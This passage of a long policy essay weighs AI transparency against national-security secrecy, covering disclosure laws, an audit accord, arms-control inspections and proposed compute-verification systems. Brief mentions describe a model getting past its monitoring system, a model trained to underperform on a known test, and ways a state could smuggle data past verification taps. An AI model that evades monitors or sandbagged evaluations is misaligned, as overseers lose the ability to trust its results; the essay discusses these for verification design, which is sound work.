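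A rival that obtained these documents could estimate the number of chips, as state A did with state B's declaration. The Act requires officials to protect trade secrets and security interests, but the Commission is a foreign authority for an American company.

A voluntary code of practice that the Commission published in July 2025 gives companies one way to show that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Signatories give the EU's AI Office their full safety framework and a risk report on each of their most advanced models. They publish summaries only when needed to assess or reduce systemic risks, and may omit commercial secrets and details that would weaken their safeguards. The code also makes the board, or an equivalent body, responsible for assurance that risk management is adequate. *How frontier AI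 companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) examines this duty.

The AI Act doesn't apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. If a company sells the same system to an army and to the public, the Act still covers the civilian version. The code also exempts secrets that a company's home country forbids it to share under national security laws. The US government could therefore keep details from the EU by classifying them.

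| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Public** | Safety framework; report on each new model | Much the same | Summary of training material; some summaries of risk reports |
| **Officials only** | Risks from internal models; incident reports | Incident reports; whatever the new office adds | Compute, training time, energy use, full risk reports, incident reports |
| **Grounds for redaction** | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, other laws | Much the same | Commercial secrets and the strength of safeguards |
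| **Military and security uses** | Gives way to conflicting federal contracts | Largely follows California's definitions | Excludes systems with only these uses |

Exemptions for military use leave a large gap in the transparency laws of all three places. Governments have strategic reasons not to fill it voluntarily, and Pozniak and Sania add that their AI suppliers also face commercial and contractual pressure to say little.

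### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. It is two pages long and voluntary, though Trump called it morally binding. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of oversight the companies accepted:

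- controls that monitor what a model can do, and whether it behaves as intended, during training and use
- an internal team that checks the controls
- an outside auditor or evaluator who assesses whether they work
- an independent committee of the board, which receives reports from all of them

The Accord set no dates, but the companies agreed on some in December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that each company must set up its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls by 31 December. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance by the same date. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

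Neither the four layers nor the new deadlines give auditors a right to see particular records, models or staff. To judge whether a company monitors its models properly during training, an auditor would need to know a lot about the training. The company could refuse to share that information, calling it its most valuable secret, and the auditor could not cite any provision of the Accord in response.

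The results need not be public either. Auditors report to the board committee, and the companies have promised to announce only the roadmap. Foreign intelligence services and the public will therefore both learn very little from the audits. California's law makes a little more information public, because it requires large developers to publish how much outside evaluators helped assess a new model's risks.

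The Accord also doesn't specify who may act as an auditor. Desai (2026, *Schellman CEO*), who heads a firm that sells such assessments, points out that a company could hire the people who designed its controls to judge them, or limit the audit to topics where it expects to do well. Stricter rules might bring Desai's firm more business, but the objection is still a good one because customers could mistake a narrow audit for approval of the whole system.

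### The OpenAI dismissals

In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI said they would welcome outside evaluators inside their companies. A letter backed by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton then set out conditions for such arrangements, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026). Within weeks, a dispute at OpenAI showed that the limits on these conversations could be unclear.

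On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals were unrelated to raising safety concerns or speaking out.

The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests ahead of safety, the Associated Press reported. Korbak recalled being told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, the outside evaluator, and replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared that OpenAI's communication about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

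Parts of both accounts could be true. Talking to METR may have been Korbak's job, and OpenAI may still have had rules about what he could say and how. A company can't protect its secrets if every employee decides alone what to share. But if employees can lose their jobs for misjudging an unclear limit, they will tell evaluators less than they are allowed to, and the evaluators won't know what was left out.

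California's whistleblower rules might not have helped. SB 53 protects employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a serious danger or a violation of the law to the state attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over them, or a colleague in a similar role who can investigate the problem. An outside evaluator such as METR isn't on that list. Developers must publish how they use outside assessors, but they don't have to say what employees may tell those assessors.

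Companies also want control over what evaluators publish. Four days after the announcement, Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control because they feared for their trade secrets. Anthropic acknowledged that it approves reports by new evaluators, and OpenAI defended removing confidential information, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026). The companies were also considering having staff supervise evaluators and barring evaluators from working for several competing laboratories, according to a Ukrainian news site's summary, *OpenAI и Anthropic скрывают риски ИИ*.

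Barring evaluators from working for competitors would reduce the risk that they carry one company's methods to another. But it would also make each evaluator dependent on a single client and unable to compare companies. Supervision could prevent accidental leaks, but employees might be less frank with a manager in the room.

### The case for military-grade security

Some security specialists think the focus on disclosure misses a greater danger, the theft of models. *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* (Arnold, 2025) responds to a proposal by Anthropic's Dario Amodei for a national law requiring developers to disclose their safety tests and plans. Arnold thinks such a law would be reasonable but inadequate, because publishing a safety plan would not stop a Chinese spy from stealing the model.

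Arnold relies heavily on an April 2025 report by the consultancy Gladstone AI, which found serious weaknesses at every stage of development. It described attacks that could disable a data centre for less than $20,000, and Chinese-made parts that could give Beijing access. Secure data centres and supply chains take years to build, while models improve within months, so Arnold wants the government to start immediately.

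Under Arnold's scheme, the rules would depend on how dangerous a model is. Low-risk models would face almost no regulation. Developers of intermediate-risk models would have to disclose and test more, but the state would enforce secrecy for the models' weights and new algorithms. The most dangerous models would be state secrets, and their developers would need security clearances and work in government-audited data centres.

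Arnold, who has written books on the harm that excessive government secrecy does, would still keep mandatory disclosure for the middle group. Companies can also strengthen security while disclosing more, since protecting model weights doesn't prevent them from publishing test results. SB 53 requires large developers to explain how they protect unreleased weights. IFP recommends combining a federal transparency law with stronger protection for weights and more work against foreign spies.

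Transparency laws do conflict with national security secrecy for the models in Arnold's most dangerous group. If such a model and the methods used to build it are state secrets, the public will know less about it than about less dangerous models, outside scientists will have trouble checking whether it is safe, and employees who object could face criminal charges rather than dismissal.

### What secrecy can hide

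Officials and companies can use real secrets to protect themselves from embarrassment. In October 1948 an American B-29 bomber carrying secret electronic equipment crashed in Georgia, and three of the dead were civilian engineers. Their widows sued, but the Air Force refused to produce its accident report, saying that disclosure would endanger military secrets. In 1953 the Supreme Court accepted the refusal without reading the report.

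In 2000 the daughter of one of the engineers found a declassified copy of the accident report. It said very little about the secret equipment, but described serious maintenance failures, including missing heat shields that were meant to help prevent engine fires. An appeals court refused to reopen the case in 2005, partly because details about the aircraft might have been useful to an enemy in the early Cold War. So the Air Force may not have acted in bad faith. But the judges in 1953 had not read the report, so they could not tell whether the Air Force was protecting a secret or hiding a mistake.

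AI companies' secrets can also overlap with evidence of danger. A description of how a model got past its monitoring system might help a competitor understand how both work, but it would also show that the system failed. If the developer alone decides what to remove, it has a commercial reason to treat the whole description as a secret.

Companies also invoke foreign rivals to resist rules they dislike for other reasons. When Mark Zuckerberg testified to the US Senate in April 2018, a photographer captured his notes. They included a prepared answer that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies, in case senators suggested it. OpenAI's 2025 request for relief from state AI laws relied on a similar argument.

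The threat of espionage can be real even when it gives a company a convenient reason for secrecy, as the attempts to break into METR's systems show. Amodei's support for a disclosure law also suggests that Anthropic doesn't use China as an excuse to refuse all disclosure, although the law would mostly require what large developers already do.

One way to test a company's claim that it needs secrecy is to look at whom it keeps the information from. If it removes a training method from a public report but shows it to officials with security clearances, it is probably worried about competitors and spies. If it withholds a failed safety test result even from those officials, foreign espionage is a much weaker explanation. Anthropic's refusal to give a British parliamentary committee its full METR assessment falls between these cases, because the committee promised confidentiality but belongs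 to a foreign, though friendly, country.

### Tiers, delays and cleared reviewers

**Tiered disclosure** gives different readers different amounts of detail, as California and the EU already do. Arnold sorts models by danger, with more secrecy for more dangerous ones. California mostly sorts information by who needs it, so the public can learn that a model is dangerous without learning how to build it. California's approach is better for citizens and need not help a rival much more if the company keeps its methods and weights secret. It also fits Green and Long's advice to reveal what a rival can't easily counter or copy.

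Officials who receive companies' disclosures become targets for espionage. A spy who broke into California's Office of Emergency Services could read several companies' internal risk summaries at once. SB 53 limits access to staff who need the information, and asking for summaries rather than raw data reduces what a spy could steal.

Delayed publication works well for secrets that soon lose their value. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in software, normally gives the software's maker 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details. An AI developer could similarly delay publishing prompts that defeat its safeguards.

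Delayed publication is harder to apply to training methods, because the delay has to be longer than the rival's lag. Suppose a Chinese laboratory is eight months behind and would find a method by itself in that time. Publishing the method after six months would save the laboratory two months, while publishing it after a year would save it nothing. But citizens would then wait a year for evidence about a model that its developer had probably replaced. A company could avoid much of this problem by publishing the risk at once and delaying only the method.

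Reviewers with security clearances can see secrets immediately without passing them on. The American government already has a similar arrangement. In June 2026 Trump signed an order that asks developers to give the government early access to their most advanced models, with a central role for the National Security Agency, according to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026). The government can have a model for up to 30 days before the developer shares it with other trusted partners. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

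The main weakness of cleared reviewers is that they may find a problem and be unable to tell the public. Ron Wyden, a member of the Senate intelligence committee, knew that the National Security Agency was collecting Americans' phone records in bulk. In 2011 he warned that people would be angry when they learned how the government was interpreting the law, but secrecy rules prevented him from explaining why. Most Americans found out only in June 2013, from documents that Edward Snowden had leaked.

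A government can also choose reviewers who are unlikely to embarrass it, or withdraw the clearance of one who does. Reviewers would be more useful to the public if they had the right to publish a short conclusion that neither the company nor the government could edit, for example that a company had removed a failed test and labelled it a trade secret. They could check a random sample of redactions instead of all of them. If one in ten of a company's redactions were unjustified, a reviewer who checked 30 would have about a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one of these.

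For security uses of AI, where even the existence of a system may be secret, Pozniak and Sania suggest letting reviewers test the system on invented scenarios. The reviewers could see how it behaves in a crisis without reading any real intelligence. They would still have to trust the government to give them the system it actually uses.

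## How have inspection rules protected secrets while still checking compliance?

States have occasionally agreed on inspections that let inspectors answer one question while hiding most other information from them. The most detailed example is the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed in December 1987. It banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, and by May 1991 the two countries had eliminated 2,692 of them. Many of these missiles were carried on trucks that could move at night, so satellites alone could not check the ban.

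### Why Washington dropped "anytime, anywhere"

The United States first asked for the right to inspect almost any missile-related site at any time. According to The Foreign Service Journal (2012), some officials in the Reagan administration backed this demand because it was unrealistic and they did not want a treaty.

Accounts differ on when Washington made the proposal. Coe and Vaynman place it in the talks of 1980 to 1983, when Moscow refused. The National Security Archive (2019) dates it to March 1987 and says Moscow surprised the Americans by accepting. An NZPA-Reuter report from that month, *U.S. seeks on-site policing of N-missiles pact*, mentions inspections and "a permanent presence" at key installations, which sounds narrower than the proposal. When Gorbachev met the US secretary of state in April 1987, he offered more inspection than the Americans were ready for.

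Soviet inspectors would gain the same rights in the United States that the Americans gained in the Soviet Union. As Coe and Vaynman recount, American officials feared for their stealth technology, radar and industrial processes, and decided they could not accept their own proposal. The CIA even recommended doing without inspections. Paul Nitze, Reagan's arms control adviser, explained the decision a week after the signing, in a speech reprinted in the CIA's *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence* (1988). Nitze said that only unlimited inspections could offer any hope of guaranteeing that no missile was hidden, but that giving Soviet inspectors the same right was not in the American interest.

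Soviet leaders had meanwhile become less afraid of inspections. They had concluded that their generals resisted mainly to hide waste and incompetence, so inspectors might embarrass the army without weakening the country.

### The factory gate at Votkinsk

The hardest problem was a missile plant at Votkinsk, about 1,000 kilometres north-east of Moscow. It had assembled the banned SS-20 and was still assembling the SS-25, an intercontinental missile that the treaty allowed. The two had similar first stages and left the plant in similar canisters on similar railcars. The Americans feared that an SS-20 could leave inside an SS-25 canister.

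The missiles differed further up. The SS-20 had two stages and the SS-25 had three, and their second stages were 2.87 and 3.07 metres long respectively, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, a chapter from a history of the inspections. An engineer allowed to examine the missile could have identified it at once, but would also have learned a lot about one of the newest Soviet weapons.

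Instead, up to 30 Americans lived beside the plant and watched it day and night, with the right to stay for 13 years. They could not go in. The inspection rules, printed in the U.S. Department of State's *Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces Treaty* (1987), worked like this:

1. Anything big enough to hold an SS-20, or its longest stage, had to leave through one gate, with one road and one railway line.
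2. Soviet officials declared each such shipment and stated whether it contained a missile.
3. The inspectors weighed and measured vehicles, and waved through any that were too small or too light.
4. They could scan a declared missile inside its canister to find the length and diameter of its stages.
5. Eight times a year they could have the front of a canister opened and look in, but the missile stayed inside.

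The scanner let inspectors determine whether a missile was of the banned type without seeing the technical details of the permitted type. Coe and Vaynman credit the Americans with the idea, but according to the history, Soviet negotiators proposed it.

The eight canister openings were a backup in case someone fooled the scanner. If 80 missiles left the plant in a year and ten were disguised SS-20s, inspectors who opened eight canisters at random would have about a 67 per cent chance of finding at least one.

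Inspectors also used a neutron detector to check missiles at Soviet bases. The SS-20's three warheads give off a different pattern of neutrons from the SS-25's single warhead, so inspectors could tell the missiles apart from a reading taken outside the canister. The Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment* describes how an American team visited one SS-20 base and one SS-25 base in 1989 to take readings for comparison. Dupree's *Radiation detection in treaty verification* notes that these neutron measurements were the treaty's only check on the nuclear parts of the weapons. Inspectors later used the same equipment for START and New START, according to Sandia Lab News.

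### The scanner dispute of March 1990

The two governments had agreed on what to measure, but Soviet officials still had to approve the scanner's documents, equipment and operating procedures. In February 1990 they raised concerns about X-ray safety, joint operation and the storage of the magnetic tapes. AI monitoring raises a similar concern about storage, because a state may worry about what a rival will later find in old data.

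On 1 March the Soviets refused to let the Americans scan a railcar carrying a missile out of the plant. It sat in a building in the American compound for eight days. Then the plant's managers took it away, and two more missiles left without a scan, according to the Federation of American Scientists' history, although the Americans did get to open the first canister. The US secretary of state protested to the Soviet foreign minister, and experts from both countries spent five days at Votkinsk working out new procedures. The scanner was in regular use by the end of the month, almost two years after the treaty took effect.

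### What the treaty could not catch

Apart from the factory gate, inspectors could go only to sites on an agreed list, which they visited at short notice. The number of these visits fell from 20 a year to ten. The Soviet Union could have hidden missiles in a forest or built them at an undeclared factory, and the inspectors would have had no right to look there.

American agencies disagreed on how many SS-20s existed. Moscow declared 650. According to press reports in the CIA's file, the CIA had expected 550 to 600, while the Defense Intelligence Agency estimated 1,000 to 1,200. Senator Jesse Helms accused Moscow of hiding up to 300.

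Nitze argued that Moscow could not test hidden missiles, train troops to use them or maintain bases for them without the United States noticing, so a secret force would soon be of little military use. The aim was to detect any violation large enough to matter, early enough to respond. Both governments could accept a treaty that missed smaller violations, because catching those too would have exposed secrets that mattered more to each of them than a few unusable missiles.

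No secret SS-20 force ever came to light. The treaty later failed over a cruise missile, which the Votkinsk scanner was not built to detect. Inspections had ended in 2001, as the treaty provided, and *After the INF Treaty* (Ryan, 2017) reports that American officials said Russia had begun violating the treaty by 2014. The United States withdrew in 2019.

A gate like this would suit AI chips quite well, because inspectors at a loading bay could count them without entering the data centre. It would not work for what the chips produce, because model weights can leave through a cable and an engineer who knows a new training method takes that knowledge home. An SS-20 missile, by contrast, was about 16 metres long and needed a road or a railway.

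Nitze's argument also applies only in part. A state can test a hidden model indoors, where satellites can't see it. Hiding the thousands of chips needed to train a frontier model would be much harder, so a large secret training run is the closest equivalent to a militarily significant violation. As methods improve, however, smaller and smaller runs will count as significant.

### Managed access to chemical sites

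The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, revived the idea that the INF negotiators had abandoned. Any member can demand a "challenge inspection" of any site in another member state, declared or not, and the accused state can't refuse. But it can use managed access, which means inspection under agreed limits. The host may:

- remove papers and cover sensitive equipment
- log off computers and switch off displays
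- restrict chemical tests to whether banned or related substances are present
- have inspectors choose a certain number of rooms at random instead of seeing them all
- in exceptional cases, admit only some of the inspectors to part of a site

A host that blocks the inspectors' view of something must make every reasonable effort to address their concern in another way. For example, a host that covers a machine might let the inspectors measure it or take a sample from a pipe beside it.

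Inspectors could use rules similar to those of the Chemical Weapons Convention in a data centre. They could count chips while sheets covered the cooling system and network cabling, and choose racks at random to check serial numbers. The rules would be much less useful for finding out what the chips had been doing. The convention lets a host wait up to 108 hours after inspectors reach the country before admitting them to the site. Traces of a nerve agent may survive a few days of cleaning, but an operator can delete the records of a computing job in seconds. Inspectors would need records that the host could not alter afterwards.

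A host also cannot hide a secret training method from an inspector who is checking it. Admitting one inspector instead of ten reduces the number of people who could leak the secret, but that one inspector could still leak it.

Another weakness of challenge inspections is that a state has to request them, and none did in the convention's first 25 years. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari (2026), in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, observe that states tend not to use this right when a great power backs the suspected violator.

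### Information barriers

Weapons scientists have designed information barriers, devices that take a secret measurement and show only a yes or a no. Inspectors can't leak the measurement because no human sees it.

Suppose a treaty requires a state to dismantle warheads, and an inspector needs to confirm that a sealed container holds a real warhead and not a dummy. A radiation detector could help, but a full reading would reveal details of the design. With an information barrier, the detector and a small computer sit inside a shielded box. The computer checks a few agreed properties, such as whether the container holds plutonium, whether the plutonium is weapons-grade and whether there is more than a certain amount. If all the answers are yes, a green light comes on. American and Russian scientists worked on such systems with the IAEA from 1996 to 2002, and Britain and Norway later built one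 together. No treaty has yet relied on one to confirm warheads.

**Both sides have to trust the box.** The host fears that it will store or transmit the reading. The inspector fears a hidden switch that turns the light green for a dummy. Once the box has measured a real warhead, the host won't let the inspector take the box away to examine it. One remedy is to build several identical boxes and let the inspector choose at random which to use and which to take home and dismantle. Another is to keep the electronics very simple. Researchers at Princeton built a prototype around a 1970s processor that has about 3,500 transistors and came out long before anyone had a reason to sabotage it for this purpose.

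Even a yes-or-no answer reveals some information. If the inspector could keep asking whether a secret mass exceeds a threshold, changing the threshold each time, ten well-chosen questions would narrow a mass between 0 and 8 kilograms to a range of about 8 grams. The two sides therefore have to agree on the questions beforehand and limit how often the inspector can ask them.

Of all these designs, the information barrier is the best suited to secrets that people can remember, because only the machine reads them. A sealed computer could load a model's weights, run an agreed set of tests and report whether the score passed a limit. The two sides would first need to agree on the tests, though. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) point out in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that nuclear checks rely on physical measurements that experts can compare with objective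 standards, and that AI has nothing equivalent for detecting harmful behaviour in advance. Unlike plutonium, which is the same everywhere, a model could also be trained by its developer to do badly on a known test.

The box would also be harder to trust, because a computer that can run a frontier model needs chips with tens of billions of transistors, too many for either side to check. Cryptographic methods may reduce how much the two sides need to trust the hardware.

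### Neutral inspectors

Neutral inspectors from a third party could in theory remove the trade-off between transparency and security by seeing everything and telling the monitoring state only whether its rival was complying. In the harder version of the earlier invented example, state A needed a 68 per cent chance of detecting cheating, but state B could safely allow A's own inspectors only a 55 per cent chance. A neutral body with a 90 per cent chance of detecting cheating would satisfy both states.

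Coe and Vaynman name two fears that stand in the way of inspection by a neutral body. State A may suspect that the inspectors are biased and would conceal violations. If they reported only seven in ten of the violations they found, A's chance of learning about cheating would fall from 90 to 63 per cent, which is too low for a deal. State B may fear that A's spies will penetrate the body, as American intelligence did with UNSCOM in Iraq. Both fears are hard to calm at once because putting A's citizens on the team would make a cover-up less likely but a leak more likely.

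Rival states have rarely relied on outsiders to inspect treaties between just the two of them. Andersson Sundén and colleagues used a database at Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre to compare 99 ways of checking compliance in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. In treaties between two states, the parties did their own inspecting 95 per cent of the time. Treaties with many members used an international body about 47 per cent of the time. A pact between Washington and Beijing alone would therefore probably use American and Chinese inspectors, who would report directly to the government that the other side fears.

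A neutral AI inspectorate would also struggle to keep its staff. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of international nuclear and chemical inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers working on frontier AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million. They treat this gap as a recruitment problem, but it also threatens secrecy, because an inspector good enough to understand a laboratory's methods would be valuable to its competitors. A two-year ban on joining a competitor would help, since methods age quickly, but would be difficult to enforce across borders.

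### The Alva Myrdal Centre's plan for AI

Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose a new organisation to verify a treaty with many members, using three layers of checks. It would continuously monitor power grids, chip exports, cloud computing use and data that operators volunteered. Its inspectors would routinely visit the most important sites, and would visit others when something looked odd or a member asked. Unusual computing activity would also automatically trigger a challenge inspection, so that no government had to accuse another.

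This plan suits secrets that inspectors can remember, because it keeps people away from the algorithms most of the time. Automatic triggers would also overcome the reluctance that has left challenge inspections unused. But every false alarm would open a site to foreigners, so the members would argue about how sensitive the triggers should be. They would also have to revise the rules often, because AI changes substantially every 6 to 24 months.

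One of the centre's less demanding ideas is a promise not to obstruct other states' satellites and sensors. All ten such promises in the database are in treaties between two states. For a few years, the INF Treaty went further by letting either side ask the other, up to six times a year, to open the roofs of its mobile-missile shelters. The other side had to do so within six hours and leave the missiles on view until 12 hours after the request. Governments could similarly promise not to disguise the cooling plants of large data centres, and leaving these plants visible would reveal nothing about the models inside.

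A companion study, *Trust but Quantify* (Wan, Miars and colleagues, 2026), scored 31 arms control agreements from 0 to 100 for how intensively they check compliance. The score combines six features, including the variety of checks, how much inspectors can see and whether inspections start automatically. START I scored 58.7, the INF Treaty 53.7, the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran 48.8 and the Biological Weapons Convention only 18.8. Agreements on more dangerous weapons scored about 14 points higher on average, but with many exceptions. Wan and colleagues think politics explains the exceptions better than danger does. Washington and Moscow could demand strict checks because they had equal reason and ability to insist on them.

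They expect AI agreements to rely mostly on reporting and on triggers for further checks, and rarely to allow deep access to models or training data. That is plausible, given how much such access would expose. But the score measures how much checking a treaty includes, not how well the checking works or how many secrets it exposes. The INF Treaty would probably have scored higher with "anytime, anywhere" inspections, which the United States was unwilling to accept on its own soil.

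## Can technology prove a claim about AI without revealing the details?

Engineers can already prove some narrow facts about a computation while keeping its contents secret. It is much harder to do this for a large data centre when the governments involved would both cheat if they could, and nobody has built a complete system for it.

Suppose state B tells state A that a particular cluster ran only approved models. A wants proof, but B doesn't want to reveal its models, code or customers' questions. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft that MIRI released in June 2026, describes how A could check the claim. Its author, Naci Cankaya, calls B the prover and A the verifier.

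### Hashes and commitments

Cankaya's system depends on hash functions, which turn any amount of data into a short code. The same data always gives the same code, but changing one letter gives a completely different one. In practice, nobody can work out the data from the code or find other data with the same code.

If B sends A the hash of a record, A can't read the record, and B can't later replace it without A noticing. Cryptographers call this a commitment. A commitment can fail if the record is easy to guess. If A knows that the record contains either "yes" or "no", A can hash both words and see which result matches the hash B sent. B can prevent this by adding a long random number to the record before hashing it.

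### One request, from cable to verdict

Cankaya would divide the cluster into groups of a few hundred chips and put a network tap on each group's connection to the outside. Checking a request then works like this:

1. A customer's question enters a group of chips, and the model's answer leaves the same way. The tap copies both, along with everything else on the cable.
2. The tap hashes the traffic in batches and sends only the hashes to A and B.
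3. B calculates the same hashes from its own copy of the traffic, to confirm that the tap has not sent A anything extra. It keeps the original traffic and a list of what each batch contains.
4. Later, A picks some hashes at random and asks for the originals. B feeds them into a sealed room inside its own data centre, so A's staff never see them.
5. A, B and a third party each have a set of computers in the room that they trust. Each set checks that the originals match the hashes, then runs the question again on the model that B says it used.
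6. Each set checks whether that model is on the approved list. If all three reach the same verdict, it goes to A and B together. It contains only the hashes of the records that passed, or of any that look suspicious.

Suppose B secretly used a forbidden model to answer a question and then claimed to have used an approved one. When the computers in the room run the approved model on that question, they get a different answer from the one in the traffic. B can't change the recorded answer to match, because A already has its hash. A few thousand random checks a day would probably expose this if B did it for one answer in a thousand, but not if B did it very rarely.

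The rerun has to match exactly, which is hard because chips round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can change the result. If a chip keeps three digits, adding 0.4 to 100 twice gives 100, but adding 0.4 and 0.4 first, then 100, gives 101. B therefore has to log details such as the type of chip, the software version and how many requests the chips processed together. Cankaya has reproduced a small model's calculations exactly, including the rounding. If A accepted approximate matches, B could hide messages in the small differences.

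### What the system assumes

Cankaya assumes that state B's government and all its companies may work together to break the rules, and that state A's may work together to steal B's model weights and code. Cankaya also assumes that both states have the best hackers in the world and are restrained only by not wanting to get caught.

Neither side trusts any chip that the other could have tampered with. Cankaya mentions an experiment in which researchers sabotaged a chip by changing only the chemical treatment of its silicon, a change that is nearly impossible to detect even with an electron microscope. Both sides have to trust only simple parts that they can take apart, such as glass splitters that send the same light signal down two fibres. Guards and cameras also have to protect the equipment, and inspectors have to check random samples of it.

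The system should cost less than 10 per cent as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1 per cent. For 100,000 chips at $30,000 each, that means less than $300 million, or ideally $30 million. These are targets, chosen because Cankaya expects governments and companies to reject anything more expensive. The system should also fit existing data centres and take weeks or months to install, not years.

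B might try to smuggle results past the taps, for example by making its chips give off faint radio signals. Cankaya thinks limiting such leaks to less than a few thousand bits a second is far more practical than stopping them completely. At 1,000 bits a second, B would need about 250 years to smuggle out a terabyte of model weights, but it could send about 20 words of text every second. So the limit would stop B from secretly training a large model there and taking it away, but not from getting a limited number of answers out of a forbidden model.

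The sealed room needs much stricter protection because A's own computers handle B's secrets inside it, and even a few leaked bits could matter. But the room may need only three racks of equipment, so B can guard it far more heavily than a whole data centre.

### What nobody has built yet

Network taps are ordinary products that stock exchanges and police forces already use. Several other parts of the system don't exist in the form it needs:

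- **A traffic cleaner** that removes hidden signals from network traffic and that nobody can reprogram. Researchers at Rice University have built one, but on a programmable switch.
- **Taps for training clusters.** Chips that train a model together exchange far more data than chips that answer questions, and engineers don't yet know whether they can tap those faster cables cheaply.
- **Mass-produced power filters.** Chips can leak signals through the electricity supply, but workers assemble and test most of the best filters by hand.
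- **A secure way to install and power the sealed room**, and an alarm that B can't silence.

Taps also can't show what a group of chips holds in memory. Cankaya suggests that A could fill the memory with random data, then ask for pieces of it and time how quickly B returns them. If B had kept a forbidden model there, it would have to store some of the random data elsewhere. Fetching that data from another server would take one or two microseconds, roughly ten times as long as reading it from local memory. Nobody has yet shown that this works between neighbouring servers.

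Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration version of the tap and traffic cleaner to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. A charity could fund that. Testing the device with attacks until both governments trust it would probably take much longer.

### Six ways to check the same claim

Network taps are one of six methods that Baker and colleagues describe for checking large-scale AI development. They call the methods layers, because a state could use several at once and still have some protection if one failed. The table also shows what each method could leak.

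| Method | What could leak | Who must trust whom | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Security features in chips** | Little if they work, but possibly models and data if A knows of a flaw | Both sides must trust the chip's designer and manufacturer | Some are common, but states could probably defeat them |
| **Network taps** | How busy the cluster is, or the traffic itself if the tap is faulty | Both sides must examine the taps or check their output | Ordinary taps exist, but versions for rival states need more work |
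| **Power meters and other sensors** | When training starts and stops, and perhaps the model's structure | A must trust the readings, and B must trust that the sensors record nothing extra | They could fit existing chips, but the analysis needs more research |
| **Whistleblowers** | Anything the employee knows | A must believe the employee, and B must trust the employee to report only violations | Nearly ready |
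| **Interviews** | Who works on what, and any secrets that slip out | A must judge whether staff are lying, and B must trust them to keep other secrets | Nearly ready |
| **National intelligence** | Anything the spies find | A needs no trust in B, but other countries must trust A's account | States already use it |

Baker and colleagues think states will probably be able to evade the technical methods until researchers make substantial progress. The methods that rely on people are ready sooner, but nobody knows how well they would work, because that depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are.

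Several layers add less protection if they can fail for the same reason. Suppose each of the six has a 50 per cent chance of catching a violation. If they are fully independent, the chance that at least one catches it is 98 per cent. But if one flaw would defeat all three technical methods, and one small loyal team could defeat the other three, the chance falls to 75 per cent.

### Secure hardware

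The chip features encrypt a computation while it runs, so that even the computer's owner can't read it. The chip then signs a statement of which software it ran, using a secret key that the manufacturer installed. Such a chip could in principle sign the claim that it had run only approved models, so A would not need a sealed room.

But A then has to trust the manufacturer. Most leading AI chips are American designs, so Beijing would worry that Washington knew how to read them, and Washington would worry that Chinese engineers had physical control of them. MIRI warns that existing AI chips may not be secure enough against well-funded states. Cankaya therefore doesn't rely on these features.

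These methods are more useful between parties that get on reasonably well. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, points to a demonstration by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software. All three inspected the code, then ran it on data they kept private from one another. This shows that two organisations can combine their secrets in a test without exchanging them. But none of the three was likely to attack the others' equipment, as A and B would.

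### Power meters as a second opinion

A power meter could help A check for work that B had not declared. If the declared work should have used 80 per cent of the electricity that the chips consumed, A would want to know what had used the rest. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) examines how much undeclared work the uncertainty in such a calculation could conceal.

A can reduce the uncertainty by rerunning some of the declared work and measuring how much power it needs. Knowing how fast the chips were running also helps, because the same work can use different amounts of energy at different speeds. B could run the chips at a fixed speed, the chips could report their speed, or a sensor could measure it from their electromagnetic signals.

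Fixing the speed reveals the least, but it restricts how B runs its data centre. The sensor would work without B's cooperation or a trustworthy chip, but researchers have recovered details of models from similar signals, so B has good reason to refuse the sensor.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true while revealing nothing else. Suppose you have a red ball and a green ball that are otherwise identical, and a colour-blind friend doubts that they differ. Your friend holds one in each hand, puts them behind their back, and either swaps them or doesn't. You then say whether they swapped. If the balls were the same colour, you could only guess, and you would be right half the time. The chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row is less than one in a million. After 20 correct answers, your friend knows that the colours differ, but not which ball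 is red.

Cryptographers can do something similar for a calculation. In the notation of the working draft, B proves that it knows some secret *w* for which:

*C(x, w) = y*

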